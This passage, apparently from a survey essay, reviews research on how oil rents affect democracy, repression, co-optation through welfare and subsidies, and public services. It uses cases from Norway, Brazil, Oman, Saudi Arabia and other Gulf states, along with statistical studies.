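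Higher turnout is evidence against the idea that oil money made people lose interest in politics. These mayors seem to have benefited because they had jobs and favors to hand out. A separate study by Joana Monteiro and Claudio Ferraz found that windfalls in Brazil helped incumbents through only one election, which suggests that this kind of support can be short-lived.

So untaxed people may demand less, but the experimental results are mixed and the stakes were low. None of the experiments involved deciding whether to challenge a dictator, where fear could matter far more than who funds the budget. The evidence that windfalls help incumbents is more consistent. Ross counts seven studies within democracies and partial democracies, including Iran, India and the United States, and all found that windfalls kept local officials in office longer.

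### Norway and the institutions that came before oil

In Brazilian municipalities that had collected relatively little tax before the windfall, a large rise in royalties (one standard deviation) raised the mayor's chance of reelection by about 6.5 percentage points, from an average of about 30 percent. The same rise had no clear effect in municipalities that had collected relatively heavy taxes. Bhavnani and colleagues treat high local tax collection as a sign of strong institutions, and argue that in these places courts, auditors and legislators stop mayors from misusing the money.

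Tax collection is an awkward measure of institutional strength, however. The municipalities with "strong institutions" are also those where people paid more local tax, so the result fits equally well with taxpayers watching their mayors more closely. Bhavnani and colleagues got a similar result when they instead counted the local councils that let residents oversee services such as schools. But their first data on these councils date from after the royalties began, and they advise caution.

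Norway is the best-known case of a country with strong institutions before oil. It had a constitution from 1814, parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for women as well as men from 1913. Drillers discovered the large Ekofisk field in 1969. In 1972 parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate agency to oversee the industry. A 1990 law established the fund that now holds the state's oil income, and since 2001 a fiscal guideline has restrained how much of that income governments spend.

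The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whose account Bhavnani and colleagues quote, credits Norway's existing institutions with calming disputes, correcting bad decisions and keeping the government from spending too fast. She adds that the country was already rich, so its government felt no strong need for a new source of revenue.

Norway shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of oil money and remain a democracy, if it goes on taxing its people. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and its government has always relied on taxpayers. Its oil fund pays for only about a quarter of planned state spending in 2026, and taxes cover most of the rest. Norway therefore cannot show whether oil keeps autocracies in power, or what would happen if a government no longer needed taxes.

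It is also hard to tell from one country which of Norway's advantages were necessary, because it had honest officials, widespread education, a free press and a high income all at once. Norway would probably have stayed democratic without oil, as Sweden did, and oil did no obvious harm. Smith and Waldner recall Karl's argument that oil revenue helped create and sustain democracy in Venezuela, where it lasted for decades. That democracy later broke down under Hugo Chávez and his successor, so having elections before a boom is not always enough.

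In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) used the synthetic control method, which compares each country with a weighted blend of other countries whose democracy scores had followed a similar path before the discovery. If the country's score then falls below the blend's, oil may be the reason. They found that the effect varied from country to country and tended to be harmful where democracy had already been weak. This is better evidence for the role of institutions than Norway's history alone, but a coup or a war soon after the discovery could look like an effect of oil, because the blend cannot reproduce everything that was about to happen to a country.

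### Oil states as a guide to other unearned income

Anyone who uses oil states to predict the effects of some other unearned income has to take a position on these disputes. If Andersen and Ross are right, a ruler becomes less accountable when his government controls a large income for years. A brief windfall would change little, and income that stayed with private companies might not help him at all. A finding about oil also may not hold for other sources of income. In 2001 Ross estimated that exports of metals and ores did slightly more harm to democracy than the same share of oil, but by 2015 he had concluded that only petroleum was consistently associated with less democracy.

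If Haber and Menaldo's finding of no effect is correct, an autocracy with a new source of income would probably have lasted about as long without it. Menaldo later argues that the quality of the state receiving the money matters more than the money itself, and that even a weak state could gain from having more to spend. The Brazilian evidence is less encouraging about weak states, but it suggests that a government with effective auditors and courts could receive a windfall without its leaders using it to stay in power.

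If Smith and Waldner are right, the Gulf monarchies cannot serve as a general model, which is a problem because few other governments have had so much unearned income per citizen. Herb is even more skeptical of general laws. He argues that rents affect politics through many channels, which can work in opposite directions and depend on local conditions, so an average across all countries may not describe any of them well. He recommends careful studies of individual countries, which can show how a particular ruler used his oil money and what obstacles he faced.

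## Oil income and repression

Voters cannot remove most oil-funded autocrats, but strikers, crowds and mutinous soldiers sometimes can. A ruler can try to stop them by hurting or frightening anyone who might join them. Statistical studies have generally found more state violence in oil-exporting countries than in comparable countries without oil, but their results differ on which governments this applies to, and the reasons for it are hard to establish.

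### What researchers count

Most of these studies count violations of personal integrity rights: extrajudicial killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Restrictions on speech, assembly and the press are a separate category. A government that bans every march and owns every newspaper may torture few people, because few of its opponents become strong enough to threaten it.

Most studies use an index created by David Cingranelli and David Richards, which scores a country from 0 to 2 on each of the four personal integrity rights, for a total of 0 to 8. Another index, the Political Terror Scale, has five levels. For both, coders read the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and judge how common each abuse was, so the scores depend on what outsiders could find out.

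Repression that has already worked also leaves few traces. Nigeria hanged nine Ogoni activists in 1995, and the deaths count in the data for that year only, though other activists may have stayed silent for years afterward. Bove, Platteau and Sekeris (2018), in *Political repression in autocratic regimes*, model a ruler who decides how much to spend on armed force before the population decides whether to revolt. If W is the wealth he has left after paying his supporters, he can deter any revolt by spending

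lφ / (1 + lφ) × W

on force. Here l is how well people can organize, and φ is the share of the wealth that would survive the fighting. Suppose that a unit of effort by the rebels counts for half as much as a unit of the ruler's spending, and that half the wealth would survive. Then l and φ are both 0.5, and he has to spend a fifth of W. With a W of 100 he spends 20, and with a W of 1,000 he spends 200, because a richer treasury is more tempting to seize.

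If a ruler spends a fifth of his wealth on troops to threaten people, and this deters everyone from revolting, he may never have to use the troops. A count of the people they killed would then be zero, even though he rules by threat. A low score for abuse is therefore weak evidence that a ruler treats people gently, especially where he has a large security force and no open opposition.

### More guards, or less to lose

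Rents could lead to repression by paying for more soldiers, police and informers, and by reducing what a ruler loses when he hurts people. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, explain that a government that relies on taxes loses revenue through repression, because a prisoner earns little that it can tax and people who have watched the arrest may be less willing to pay. A government that relies on oil can ignore both losses, at least in the short run, though repression may still provoke unrest later.

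If rents increase repression mainly by paying for guards, repression should rise with rents per head, and oil states should have larger security forces. If they do so mainly by making lost taxes unimportant, repression should rise as the share of the budget that comes from taxes falls, and a ruler might become more violent without hiring more police. In a third explanation, modeled by Bove and colleagues, the ruler needs more force because he has more to protect. He collects no taxes, so lost revenue does not affect the result.

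Fairly good evidence shows that oil pays for armies. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui found in 2013 that oil discoveries raised military spending in countries that were not democracies, and Wright, Frantz and Geddes found that higher oil income raised it in dictatorships. Oman spent much of its new oil income on defense while it was also building schools. Bader and Daxecker report in *A Chinese Resource Curse?* (2015) that the government of Angola, where a civil war lasted from 1975 to 2002, used its oil income as collateral for arms deals. Security contractors for American oil companies also helped government troops contain a separatist movement in Cabinda, an oil-rich enclave.

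Military budgets are a poor guide to repression, however, because they include fighter jets and border garrisons and often leave out the secret police. A ruler may also be paying his officers not to overthrow him. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian rulers who fell between 1945 and 2002, and coups removed 205 of them. Wright, Frantz and Geddes suggest that oil-funded military spending prolongs autocracies by deterring coups, which would mean the spending is aimed mainly at the army. The spending figures show that oil pays for armed force, but they are much weaker evidence of how rulers use that force on the population.

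### Oil exporters compared with other countries

DeMeritt and Young tested their argument on 141 countries from 1977 to 1999. They measured abuse with the Cingranelli–Richards index, reversed so that 8 meant the most abuse. They compared countries that earned more than a third of their export revenue from fuel with the rest, and ran separate tests using oil and gas rents per person. They controlled for democracy, income, population, war, violent dissent, mountainous terrain, how insecure the leader was and the previous year's abuse.

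Fuel exporters were more abusive, though usually not at the extremes. For an otherwise average country, exporting fuel lowered the chance of a score between 0 and 2 by about 12 percentage points and raised the chance of a score of 4 or more by about 10. Most of that increase was at 4, in the middle of the scale, and the chance of the worst score rose by only 0.1 percentage points. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers avoid the worst violence because it provokes more unrest later, and oil does nothing to prevent that unrest.

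Moving from the lowest rents per person in the sample to the highest has a much larger estimated effect, raising the chance of a score between 5 and 8 by about 41 percentage points, but few countries ever make such a move. The result for rents per person was also less reliable than the result for fuel exporters. When DeMeritt and Young controlled for being in the Middle East or North Africa, it remained statistically significant for only one of their three measures of abuse, and it lost significance when they controlled for each level of democracy separately. The result for fuel exporters held in both checks.

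The more robust result is hard to interpret because it comes from a measure of dependence, which can be high simply because a country is poor. Controlling for income per head only partly removes this problem. Neither measure shows how much of the budget comes from taxes, so the study does not establish whether rulers repress more because they can ignore lost taxes or because they can afford more guards. Like Ross's early work on democracy, the study also relies heavily on comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways.

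Bove and colleagues address part of this weakness by using oil discoveries as well as production. Discoveries depend partly on luck, so they are less likely to result from repression. They report that more oil goes with more repression of the population but fewer purges of the elite. In their model, a rich ruler keeps his inner circle large because its members help him control everyone else. A ruler in the model who wants to save money may instead purge some of them and accept a small risk of revolution.

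### Which oil states repress more

Oil is only one influence on how governments treat people. Weissbrodt and Finnegan (2020) reviewed the research on why states commit abuses and conclude that democracies generally protect human rights better, especially those with independent courts, and that the gravest abuses tend to happen in armed conflicts. DeMeritt and Young controlled for democracy, but that does not show whether oil has the same effect in democracies and autocracies. Courtenay Conrad and Jacqueline DeMeritt tested this directly and found that even governments with unearned revenue avoid repression when they have to face voters.

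Nahapetyan (2021), in *Determinants of state repression*, found that resource wealth reduced respect for personal integrity rights, and that improvements in political rights removed the effect only if a country reached the level of a liberal democracy. Among autocracies, the effect was strongest under military and personalist rule, where one person controls appointments and policy. Dominant-party regimes tended not to show it. This may be because a party with branches across the country gives a ruler other ways to reward supporters and learn of trouble early, but governments that can build such parties may also differ in other ways.

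Nahapetyan also found that resource wealth led to more protest, which may provoke a violent response. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who pay no taxes make few demands. It also complicates the work of DeMeritt and Young, who controlled for dissent. If oil leads to protest and protest leads to repression, that control removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

Who buys the oil may also matter. Bader and Daxecker compared oil exports to China and to the United States for 162 countries from 1992 to 2010. Exports to China had no detectable effect on personal integrity rights. Countries that exported more oil per person to the United States had worse records, though this result was only borderline significant until Bader and Daxecker measured exports relative to the size of the exporter's economy. They attribute the difference mainly to timing. American companies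 had been in places like Saudi Arabia since the 1940s, long enough for any harm to build up, whereas China arrived in the 1990s and often had to offer cheap loans and infrastructure in exchange for access.

Bader and Daxecker's evidence does not establish that selling oil to the United States makes a government more repressive. When they tested whether changes in exports led to changes in rights, the effect of exports to the United States disappeared. They interpret this as a sign of slow, long-term harm, but acknowledge that the United States may instead have formed early ties with governments that were already repressive, which would produce the same result. The dispute over oil and democracy has the same ambiguity.

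Angola also shows why rents need not lead to more violence once a war is over. Bader and Daxecker quote the anthropologist Jon Schubert on how the Angolan government dealt with critics in churches and civic groups after 2002. It might make a critic head of some department, provide a new four-wheel-drive vehicle and pay the children's school fees instead of making threats, which would count as an improvement on an index of torture.

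### When killing pays

Mass killing removes people, while torture and arrests are usually meant to change how they behave. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) ask when mass killing would be rational for a group that cares only about its own income. They predict that it is most likely where resource rents are large, labor is unproductive, a few large groups divide the society, and institutions limit how unequally the rulers can share the rents.

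The 2010 version of *Strategic Mass Killings*, by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, gives a longer account of the reasoning. In its model, a country has two groups, one of which controls the government. They may fight, and whichever group holds power afterward can kill or expel members of the other. The rulers must give the other group at least a minimum share of public spending, set by that group's size. Killing or expelling its members leaves the rulers more of the rents, but they lose what the victims would have produced.

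Suppose the ruling group has 6 million members, the other group has 4 million, and the country earns $10 billion a year in rents, which the rulers must share by headcount. The other group gets $4 billion. If the rulers killed or drove out 2 million of its members, its share would fall to a quarter, or $2.5 billion, and the rulers would keep another $1.5 billion. If each victim's work had been worth $500 a year to the rulers, they would lose $1 billion and still gain $500 million overall. If it had been worth $1,000, they would lose $2 billion, more than they gained. Even at $500, they would lose overall if the rents were only $5 billion, because they would keep just $750 million more.

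This result depends on the duty to share. If the rulers could give the other group nothing, they would gain no rents by killing its members, however little those people produced. In this model, people who are useless to a ruler become targets only if they also have a claim on his money. Esteban and colleagues conclude that outside pressure on a bad government to treat a minority more fairly could make killing more attractive to it, and they expect the same danger in a move toward democracy.

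Their leading example is Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians in 2003. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people fled their homes. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, its people were poor, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. Most of the oil lay outside Darfur. That is compatible with the model, in which the groups compete over national revenue, but the violence may also have had causes unrelated to oil, such as the government's war against Darfuri rebels.

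To test the theory, Esteban and colleagues used records of mass killings from the Political Instability Task Force, a research project funded by the US government. They examined which countries had mass killings and, using data that followed ethnic groups over time, which groups were massacred or forcibly resettled. Both sets of results supported the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds. In the 2010 version of the paper, autocracy no longer predicted mass killing once they accounted for the tendency of mass killing to continue from one year to the next and for some unmeasured differences between countries.

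Mass killing is rare, which severely limits any such test. About fifty episodes have occurred since the Second World War, killing between 12 and 25 million people. A dataset with thousands of country-years still contains only those episodes, some of them in the same country, so a few doubtful cases could change the estimates. Episodes are also concentrated in civil wars. About a third of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 involved mass killing, compared with none of 23 wars between states. The results give reason to worry about a poor, divided country with large rents and a civil war, but they offer little guidance about a rich and peaceful oil monarchy. The model does not cover a ruler who kills members of his own group.

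### Repression without rents

Rents may make repression easier, but rulers without them have often repressed their people too. Some of the worst governments of the twentieth century had hardly any rents. Esteban and colleagues mention Cambodia, China during the Cultural Revolution and Stalin's Soviet Union as places where governments killed on a huge scale without facing an armed rebellion. These governments depended on their people's work rather than income from abroad, and they used force to make people work. The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities and made the inhabitants grow rice, and Stalin's prisoners dug mines and cut timber.

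Repression within an oil state can also change for reasons other than oil income. Saudi Arabia executed 172 people in 2023, according to Amnesty International figures in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Saudi Arabia records historic number of executions for the second consecutive year*. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia record number of executions in 2025* (2026) gives 345 for 2024 and at least 356 for 2025, both records. Executions doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the kingdom's oil income did not. Analysts mostly attribute the increase to a "war on drugs", according to CP24's *Saudi Arabia sets executions record in 2025, putting 356 people to death* (2026), and 243 of the 2025 executions were for drug offenses.

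These figures come largely from the official Saudi Press Agency. ALQST warns in *Highest execution toll ever recorded in Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the authorities carry out some executions in secret, so the true number may be higher. The pace has since slowed. The European Saudi Organisation for Human Rights documented 108 executions in the first half of 2026 in *108 Saudi Arabia* (2026). Courts ordered these executions, so an index of killings outside the law would mostly leave them out.

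Foreigners make up about two-fifths of Saudi Arabia's population but were 193 of the first 340 people executed there in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Saudi Arabia has executed a record 340 persons this year* (2025). All but 11 of the 193 had been convicted of drug crimes. Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) counts 39 foreigners among the 61 people executed for drug offenses in 2026 by mid-June. Foreign workers pay no income tax on their wages and employers can replace them, which fits the argument that rulers are harsher when they lose little by it. But smugglers also use foreigners as couriers, so a campaign against smuggling would catch many of them under any tax system. China, which gets most of its revenue from taxes, keeps its executions secret, but Amnesty International believes it executes more people than any other country.

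## Buying consent with welfare

Besides using police and prisons to make opposition dangerous, a ruler can make it less attractive by providing free hospitals, government jobs and cheap electricity, because people who depend on these benefits may lose them if he falls. Buying political quiet with jobs, money or services is called co-optation.

### Who can take it away

The same free clinic can be a right, an act of charity or a means of co-optation, depending on what stops the government from closing it. Where people have a right to health care, the government may have to change the law to close the clinic, and patients can go to court or vote against it. A charitable ruler can close the clinic whenever he loses interest, because the patients have no hold over him. A ruler who opened it to keep people quiet can also close it by decree, but he then risks the unrest he wanted to prevent, so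 his patients are protected only by their ability to cause trouble.

A ruler can grant or withdraw patronage for a small elite one person at a time. He can cancel one general's import license without touching anyone else's, although the general may have soldiers he can use to resist. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, separate such personal favors from benefits open to every citizen. They asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending, and concluded that the benefits open to all did more than private favors to uphold the bargain between rulers and citizens. However, most of Qatar's residents are foreign workers, who have no part in that bargain.

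### Two sultans of Oman

Rulers with similar oil wealth have spent it very differently. Eibl and Hertog put resource rents slightly above $8,000 per person in both Oman and Equatorial Guinea between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president controls the oil money, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years.

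Child mortality normally counts deaths before age five and infant mortality only those before age one, so the real gap should be even wider. But 263 would be extraordinarily high for infants alone, so the paper may be using two names for one measure. Oman also started earlier, exporting oil by 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's boom began only in the mid-1990s. Even so, after years of oil income, Equatorial Guinea still did worse than the sub-Saharan average, while Oman did far better than the Middle Eastern average.

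Oil money alone did not make Oman's rulers generous. When drillers found oil there in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said ruled one of the poorest countries in the region, and most of his subjects could not read. He was determined to stay out of debt and typically stalled the few health and education projects he had started, which frustrated his British advisers. He also thought schools were dangerous, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In his 1968 budget, he allocated 75 percent of spending to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

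By then the sultan was facing a rebellion that had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, in the south. The rebels complained mainly that Oman stayed undeveloped while its oil income grew and its neighbors prospered. In 1968 they declared themselves Marxists and set out to overthrow the governments of Oman and other Gulf states, which turned a regional revolt into a center-seeking threat, meaning an organized movement that wants to take over the national government. In 1969 a second group began organizing discontented young people across the rest of the country. That December the British consul general doubted that the sultan could survive beyond 1971.

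When the second group attacked the armed forces in 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Within days Qaboos decided to provide schools, health facilities and water. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. Total government spending more than doubled in 1971 and grew by another 70 percent in 1972. Because oil income was rising fast, Qaboos could do this without underfunding the army, and in 1975 he still devoted 45 percent of a much larger budget to defense and security. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels in Dhofar and suppressed their allies elsewhere.

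Eibl and Hertog base much of this account on confidential reports by British diplomats, which record Qaboos's view that development was important to Oman's stability. The diplomats had little reason to flatter him in private, and they had been scathing about his father. But Britain helped put him on the throne, and its advisers remained influential after Oman ended its protectorate treaty in 1971. If Britain was worried about revolution in the Gulf, it might have pressed for schools even if the sultan had not wanted them. Eibl and Hertog reply that Qaboos repeatedly asked for projects himself, and that other Arabian monarchies expanded welfare under similar threats, some of them without a colonial power or a palace coup.

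Five years of rebellion did not change Said's mind, and he kept spending on soldiers. Omanis got schools and clinics because people close to him concluded that his policy would lead to their overthrow as well as his, and they were able to remove him.

### Threatened oil states compared with others

To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog tested their explanation on countries around the world from 1950 onward. They used expert ratings, from 0 to 4, of how much movements outside normal electoral politics threatened each government, and counted a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as center-seeking, and movements for secession or autonomy as separatist. A country counted as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 a year in oil rents per person.

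They then used a version of the synthetic control method, comparing each threatened country with a blend of unthreatened ones. The table gives the average difference in secondary school enrollment over the 15 years after the threat began.

| Type of country and threat | Difference in secondary enrollment (percentage points) | Threatened countries |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich, center-seeking | +15.0 | 9 |
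| Oil-rich, separatist | +0.4 | 4 |
| Oil-poor, center-seeking | −0.5 | 13 |
| Oil-poor, separatist | −5.5 | 6 |

Only the first and last of these differences are statistically significant. In oil-rich countries facing a center-seeking threat, access to basic health care and education also became more equal, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Primary enrollment rose too, but a second statistical method did not confirm that result. The second method also gave some evidence that separatist threats raise secondary enrollment where oil income is high, so the two kinds of threat may differ less than the table suggests.

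Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that better clinics do little to change the minds of separatists, who want to leave the country. People who might support a takeover of the national government are easier to win over with services. A poor government may have to choose between funding these services and funding soldiers, while an oil-rich one can pay for both. Many oil-rich governments evidently did both, because physical repression increased after every type of threat, in oil-rich and oil-poor countries alike. A government can therefore respond to a movement by building schools for the population while imprisoning the movement's members.

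Nine countries are a small basis for a conclusion about the whole world, and rebellions do not break out at random, since poor services may help cause them. The result did hold when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa, so it isn't just a peculiarity of the Gulf. But it held only for leftist movements, not for the smaller, mixed group of religious and fascist ones. That makes sense if rulers respond to what a movement demands, since leftists usually ask for schools and clinics. The effect also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil rents with mineral rents or foreign aid, although those sums were much smaller, which would make any effect harder to detect. They did not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat do less for their people than rulers without oil.

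### How much trouble, and how much money

Eibl and Hertog knew of only one earlier theory about when oil-rich rulers provide more public goods, a 2010 model by Mare Sarr and Katharina Wick. In it, a ruler and his people may fight over the country's resources, and he can prevent the fight by spending on armed force or on public goods such as roads and schools. More resource wealth leads him to spend more on public goods if he would do badly in a fight, and less if he would do well. To test this, Sarr and Wick measured the ruler's strength by the number of soldiers per head. Eibl and Hertog object that this measure leaves out the strength of the opposition, which may be why the ruler recruited the soldiers.

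Opposition may not need a permanent organization to win better public services. Mazaheri (2017), in *Oil, Dissent, and Distribution*, found that oil-rich countries with demonstrations or riots provided better water and sanitation than oil-rich countries without them. Nonviolent mass movements were also followed by better services than violent ones. Eibl and Hertog expect brief unrest to have little lasting effect, but Mazaheri studied year-to-year changes, so they could both be right. A milder government might also tolerate more protest and provide better water anyway, in which case protest would explain less of the difference in services.

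Whether a ruler buys consent depends on how much money he has per citizen, as well as on the threat citizens pose. Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, argue that rulers share benefits among groups in proportion to the violence each could threaten. Qatar had more than $30,000 of oil and gas rent per person in 2014, enough to give most citizens a great deal to lose in a rebellion. Rulers of populous producers such as Algeria and Iraq have much less per person. Cammett and colleagues think that at low incomes, extra private wealth may do more to help people rebel than to deter them by giving them something to lose. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, similarly conclude that transferring a large share of oil wealth to citizens can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it.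 A ruler with modest rents may therefore see force as the safer choice.

### Jobs and handouts in 2011

When uprisings spread across the Arab world in early 2011, Gulf rulers turned to cash and government jobs, which produce results faster than schools. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced $130 billion in new social spending, including 500,000 subsidized homes and 60,000 jobs, according to The New Republic. Onn Winckler writes in an article for bpb, Germany's civic education agency, that a decree of March 18 gave government employees two months' extra salary and a minimum wage of 3,000 riyals ($800) a month, and promised the unemployed 2,000 riyals a month. The 60,000 jobs were in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police, so the same salaries could quiet young job seekers and strengthen the security forces.

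In *Back to the 70s*, written soon after the uprisings, the political scientist Steffen Hertog judged that the spending seemed to have worked. Saudi Arabia had no major unrest outside Shiite towns in the Eastern Province, and attempts at wider protests fizzled out. In one survey, the share of young Saudis who thought their country was heading in the right direction rose from 60 percent in 2011 to 76 percent in 2012. But people in an absolute monarchy may be careful about what they say in a survey. The government had also banned demonstrations, and the news from Syria gave Saudis another reason to prefer calm. The spending probably helped, but we can't tell from the Saudi case how much.

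Bahrain's king also tried to buy consent, promising every family 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) days before mass protests began in February 2011. The promise did not prevent the protests, because the protesters wanted political change. The monarchy suppressed them after Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support it.

Government jobs are a costly way to buy quiet, because each new generation expects the same offer. When the jobs are undemanding, they also give citizens less reason to do work that the ruler or anyone else might need. Al-Bab (2013), a website about the Arab world, describes Gulf public jobs as well paid, undemanding and often unnecessary, and reports that governments had come to see such hiring as unsustainable. They hoped private companies would employ young citizens instead, but Hertog's research gave reason to doubt this. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) argues that the measures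 of 2011 undid some of the previous decade's efforts to move citizens into private work. Winckler quotes a warning from the International Monetary Fund that higher public salaries and generous unemployment pay discouraged people from taking private jobs. In a report for the United Nations, Hertog and Hodson (2012) likewise link weak job creation in the region to state spending and high public employment.

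### Cuts since 2014

The fall in oil prices that began in 2014 tested what would happen when rulers took back some of these benefits. In *A Brief Political Economy of Energy Subsidies*, El-Katiri and Fattouh describe cheap energy as part of an unwritten social contract in the region's oil states, in which citizens let governments exploit the oil and gas in return for a share of the rents. Hickey (2025) argues that people come to regard subsidies as an entitlement, so cutting them can contribute to serious unrest.

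Gulf governments were mostly able to cut subsidies and raise taxes without serious unrest. According to Krane's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East*, at least nine Middle Eastern governments partly withdrew subsidies for fuel, electricity or water, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain introduced a 5 percent value-added tax. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) notes that some prices had not changed for more than 50 years, and contrasts the quiet response with the chaos that followed fuel price rises in Ecuador. Krane sees this as a challenge to the usual academic account of rentier states.

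But Saudi Arabia's rulers were cautious about whom they hurt. They cut state employees' bonuses in 2016 and restored them the next year. In January 2018, days after the new tax took effect and energy prices rose, King Salman ordered an extra 1,000 riyals a month for state employees. The government ended that payment in 2020, when oil prices had crashed again, and tripled the tax to 15 percent. No large protests followed. Rulers can evidently withdraw a benefit by decree, but the Saudi government had tried to soften the earlier cuts before it risked this one.

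In October 2026 the Saudi government again combined a subsidy cut with compensation. Realtid's *Saudiarabien höjer elpriserna rejält* (2026) reports that electricity and water prices will rise in January 2027, which the economist Monica Malik calls the most significant change to utility subsidies since 2018. Most customers' water bills will double or triple. King Salman ordered 500 riyals ($133) a month for civil and military employees, retirees and households on social security, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia announces support measures as electricity and water tariffs rise* (2026).

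The payment will more than cover the increase for many recipients. Household electricity will cost 0.03 riyals more per kilowatt-hour, and a fixed charge of 70 to 100 riyals a month will replace existing meter fees, according to Shorouk News' *السعودية تعلن زيادة في أسعار الكهرباء ابتداء من 1 يناير المقبل* (2026). A household that uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay at most 160 riyals more, or 184 with tax. Its water bill should rise by no more than 67 riyals if it uses up to 30 cubic meters, based on figures in Asharq Al-Awsat's *السعودية تعدّل تعريفتي الكهرباء والمياه لتعزيز كفاءة الاستهلاك* (2026). Together the increases would come to at most about 250 riyals, half of the monthly payment.

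Saudis who work for private companies do not qualify for the payment through their jobs. The government is instead raising the wage a company must pay a Saudi for him to count fully toward its hiring quota, from 4,000 riyals to 6,000 in two steps, so employers bear the cost. Favoring soldiers and officials fits the idea that rulers pay most to those they most need, though it is also easy for the state to pay people already on its payroll. *Saudi citizens welcome new financial support measures* (Arab News, 2026) quotes a retired teacher thanking the kingdom's leadership. The newspaper is Saudi, so its quotations are not good evidence of public opinion, but the article presents the payment as a gift from the state rather than something it owed her.

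Bahrain has less room to compensate people. For 2026, the government planned to spend 4.5 billion dinars and run a deficit of about 1.1 billion, according to Semafor's *Bahrain tries to fix fiscal budget woes amid mounting debt* (2026). It is raising fuel prices and some utility tariffs, and plans a 10 percent tax on the profits of larger companies. But it did not change the two lowest price bands for electricity and water in citizens' main homes, according to Zawya's *Bahrain unveils special reform package to bolster public finances*.

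Elsewhere in the Gulf, governments increased subsidies in 2026 even as the Iran war reduced oil revenue. Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Oman spent at least $6.7 billion more than a year earlier on subsidies and related support, according to Báo Mới's *Vùng Vịnh tăng trợ cấp chi phí sinh hoạt cho người dân* (2026). Saudi Arabia had spent $11 billion on subsidies by the end of September, against $8 billion budgeted for the whole year. These rulers apparently wanted to keep living costs from rising during the war.

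### Whether welfare outlasts the threat

Leftist movements had almost vanished from Oman by the late 1970s, but the government kept providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog take this as evidence of lock-in. Once people depend on a welfare program, cutting it gives them a common grievance that opponents can organize around. Subsidies have a reputation for being "easy to enact, difficult to retract", in the words of the Baker Institute's *Navigating the Perils of Energy Subsidy Reform in Exporting Countries*. Lucy Martin's games in Uganda also support this idea, if people resent losing a benefit more than never having had it.

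A ruler who feels safe can still withdraw welfare if he would save more than he expects to lose. Suppose he earns 1,000 from oil and spends 115 on services he began during a rebellion that has since ended. If ending the services would raise his risk of overthrow by 12 percentage points, he would expect to lose 120 to save 115, so he keeps them. If it would raise the risk by only 5 points, he would expect to lose 50, so he ends them. He would also end them if the increase were still 12 points but his oil income had fallen to 500, because he would then expect to lose only 60. In this example, lock-in protects people only while they could still threaten his rule over a cut and he has enough income to lose.

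The Gulf cuts partly support both sides. Rulers raised prices and taxes that many scholars had thought they could not raise, which suggests that lock-in is weaker than it seemed. But they made the cuts when money was short, which explains the timing at least as well as any feeling of safety does. They also cut subsidies for fuel and water much more than spending on free schools and hospitals, and often gave citizens some compensation. Their caution was reasonable. Von Uexkull, Rød and Svensson expect fuel price rises to be especially likely to cause protest in countries that subsidize fuel or produce oil, because people there can blame the government and expect it to act.

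Oman has made similar choices. It spent 7.3 billion rials ($18.9 billion) on subsidies and social protection between 2021 and 2025, according to Zawya's *Oman spent $18.9bln on subsidies during 10th Plan*. But fuel subsidies fell from 730 million rials in the 2022 budget to 90 million or less by 2025. The government plans to replace cheap power and water for everyone with help for poorer households, and in 2024 it added a new social protection system to the budget. In May 2026 it lowered household electricity prices for the summer and barred companies from disconnecting customers, according to Khaleej Times's *Oman residents to pay lower electricity tariffs for summer 2026* (2026).

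Oman has provided public services for more than half a century, which is good evidence that welfare can outlast the movement that prompted it. It is weaker evidence about a ruler with nothing to fear, because Omanis could still cause trouble. When they joined the 2011 protests, the government responded with thousands of new public jobs.

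## Health and schooling in oil states

Generous welfare in an oil state does not prove that people there live longer or know more, because a ruler can keep people quiet with clinics that do little for their health and schools that teach children little. Since about 2000, researchers have compared health and schooling in oil states with those elsewhere. Some conclude that oil does harm and others that it helps, partly because they measure different things and partly because they compare oil states with different kinds of country.

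### Spending, services and results

If a government doubles its health budget, the money may go to village nurses or to a hospital in the capital that villagers can't reach, or officials may steal it. Even where clinics are good, child deaths also depend on clean water, food and the mother's schooling. A study of budgets is therefore weak evidence about services, and a study of services is weak evidence about how long people live or how much they learn.

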